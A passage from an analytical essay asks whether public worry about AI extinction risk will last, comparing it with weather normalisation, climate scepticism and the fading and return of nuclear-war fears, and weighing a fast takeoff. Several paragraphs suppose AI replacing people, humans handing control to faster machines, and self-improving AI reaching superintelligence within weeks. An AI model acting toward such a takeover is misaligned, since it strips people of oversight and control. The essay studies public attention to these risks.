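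Normalisation would work a little differently with AI. In the earlier example, an AI system began with one-hour tasks, and the task length doubled every four months. The table compares the task length with where it started and with where it was a year earlier.

| Time | Length of task | Compared with the start | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 8 hours | 8 times | 8 times |
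| After 2 years | 64 hours | 64 times | 8 times |
| After 3 years | 512 hours | 512 times | 8 times |

Someone who remembers only the past year would be equally impressed every time. That could keep attention steady, but it wouldn't make it grow, however capable AI became. If the length began to double only every eight months, it would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in a year (2^1.5). People might then decide that progress had stalled, even though AI was more capable than ever.

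This explanation depends on people judging AI by recent experience. It fits the flat results in Pew's surveys, but so does the simpler explanation that most people don't notice the progress. The weather study's findings also resemble public opinion on AI, in that many people are concerned about it but almost no one mentions it in answer to Gallup's open-ended question. The resemblance is inexact because Twitter users had once remarked on the weather and then stopped, whereas hardly anyone had ever named AI to Gallup.

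Normalisation has limits. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* found that people who had experienced more record-breaking days in 2022 were more likely to say that the year's daytime heat had been worse than in earlier years. The effect was small, less than 0.01 points on a five-point scale for each extra record day, and records had no clear effect on whether people believed in climate change. People might similarly notice when an AI system does something for the first time, but not become more worried about extinction.

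Sometimes people lose interest in a gradual danger and even become less convinced that it exists. *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism* reports that the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in 2008 to 57% in 2010. In Britain, the share who thought the climate was changing fell from 91% in 2005 to 78% in 2010. The psychologist Nicholas Pidgeon blamed several things, including the financial crisis, more prominent climate sceptics and "issue fatigue".

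This is a problem for the third premise. An unsettled question can keep people talking, but it can also bore them or leave room for doubt. People who warn about extinction from AI have less evidence to point to than climate scientists, who could cite rising temperatures, so a long wait might weaken belief in the danger faster. That hasn't happened yet. About the same share of voters told Reuters/Ipsos in 2025 and 2026 that AI could put humankind's future at risk.

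### What happened to the fear of nuclear war

Nuclear weapons have threatened humanity since the middle of the last century, but public worry about them has risen and fallen. *Paul Boyer*, a profile of the American historian, quotes his description of "peaks of intense awareness and then periods of neglect". He called the years from 1963 to the late 1970s the "Big Sleep" and was astonished by how abruptly the issue had disappeared.

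Boyer (1984) examined that period in *From Activism to Apathy*. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament* quotes his discussion of the most reassuring explanation, that people worried less because the danger had shrunk. One treaty aimed to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons and another limited some American and Soviet missiles, which supported this explanation. But Boyer contrasted the treaties with changes in the weapons themselves, and the two countries had more warheads between them in 1980 than in 1963.

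The timing suggests that people need reminders even of a danger they know is real. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and moved their tests underground. This gave parents less reason to worry about radioactive fallout in their children's milk, and probably made it easier to forget about nuclear war, although the missiles were still there.

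Fear of nuclear war came back, and protests grew rapidly after 1980, largely because of the new Reagan administration and its loose talk of nuclear war, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. An estimated five million people took part in demonstrations in the autumn of 1983. The sociologist David Meyer argues that an issue's visibility isn't necessarily connected to its urgency, and that activists had to make an extraordinary effort to make nuclear weapons visible even occasionally.

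If AI followed this pattern, people would remain aware for decades that it might replace them, but many would hardly think about it for years at a time. A treaty between the United States and China could start one of these quiet periods, whether or not it made AI safe. Pew's surveys have shown no quiet period since 2023, but that isn't strong evidence that one won't come, because the Big Sleep didn't begin until eighteen years after Hiroshima.

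AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that mostly make lasting public awareness more likely. Nuclear weapons stayed in silos and submarines, where hardly anyone saw them, while about half of American adults now use chatbots. Nuclear weapons also didn't compete with people for jobs. Even if people stopped thinking about extinction, they could still worry about losing work to AI, and AI companies would keep releasing products that reminded them of the subject.

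In some ways, though, nuclear war is easier to keep in mind. No picture of AI ending humanity compares with the photographs of Hiroshima. AI is also useful at work, unlike a missile, so people who depend on it have a reason not to dwell on its dangers.

Tomasik used the same comparison differently in 2014. He thought AI might turn out like nuclear weapons, which everyone fears but countries can't stop building because of the arms race. Lasting fear would then change very little. Trump's wish to stay ahead of China partly fits this pattern.

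### If the transition is fast

All four premises concern a soft takeoff, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay doesn't rule out a hard one. If an AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence in a few weeks, people wouldn't have years of partial replacement to remind them of the danger, and most might hear about the takeoff only after it was over.

A hard takeoff could still come after a long wait. If it happened in 2045, people would have spent two decades watching AI improve, and many might have worried the whole time. A hard takeoff would prevent years of awareness only if it came soon. Public attention depends less on the speed of the final transition than on how long people wait for it and what they see in the meantime.

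Even a gradual transition could speed up near the end. Tomasik expected that people would eventually be unable to keep up with the pace of AI thinking and would have to hand control to machines or to faster, computerised versions of human minds. Public concern would need to have its effect before then. If people became seriously worried only after mass job losses, they might not have much time left to act.

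The argument for a fast transition depends on AI becoming able to improve itself much faster than people can improve it. Since 2023, progress on broad measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index has been fairly steady, which so far favours a gradual transition. METR's estimate of a recent speed-up at Anthropic is uncertain, and even doubling the pace would fall far short of producing superintelligence in a few weeks. But years of steady progress don't rule out a sudden change, because it would come from an ability that earlier systems didn't have.

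Public opinion surveys would be bad at detecting such a change. Pew asks its question about AI roughly once a year, so a change that took a few weeks could begin and end between two surveys.
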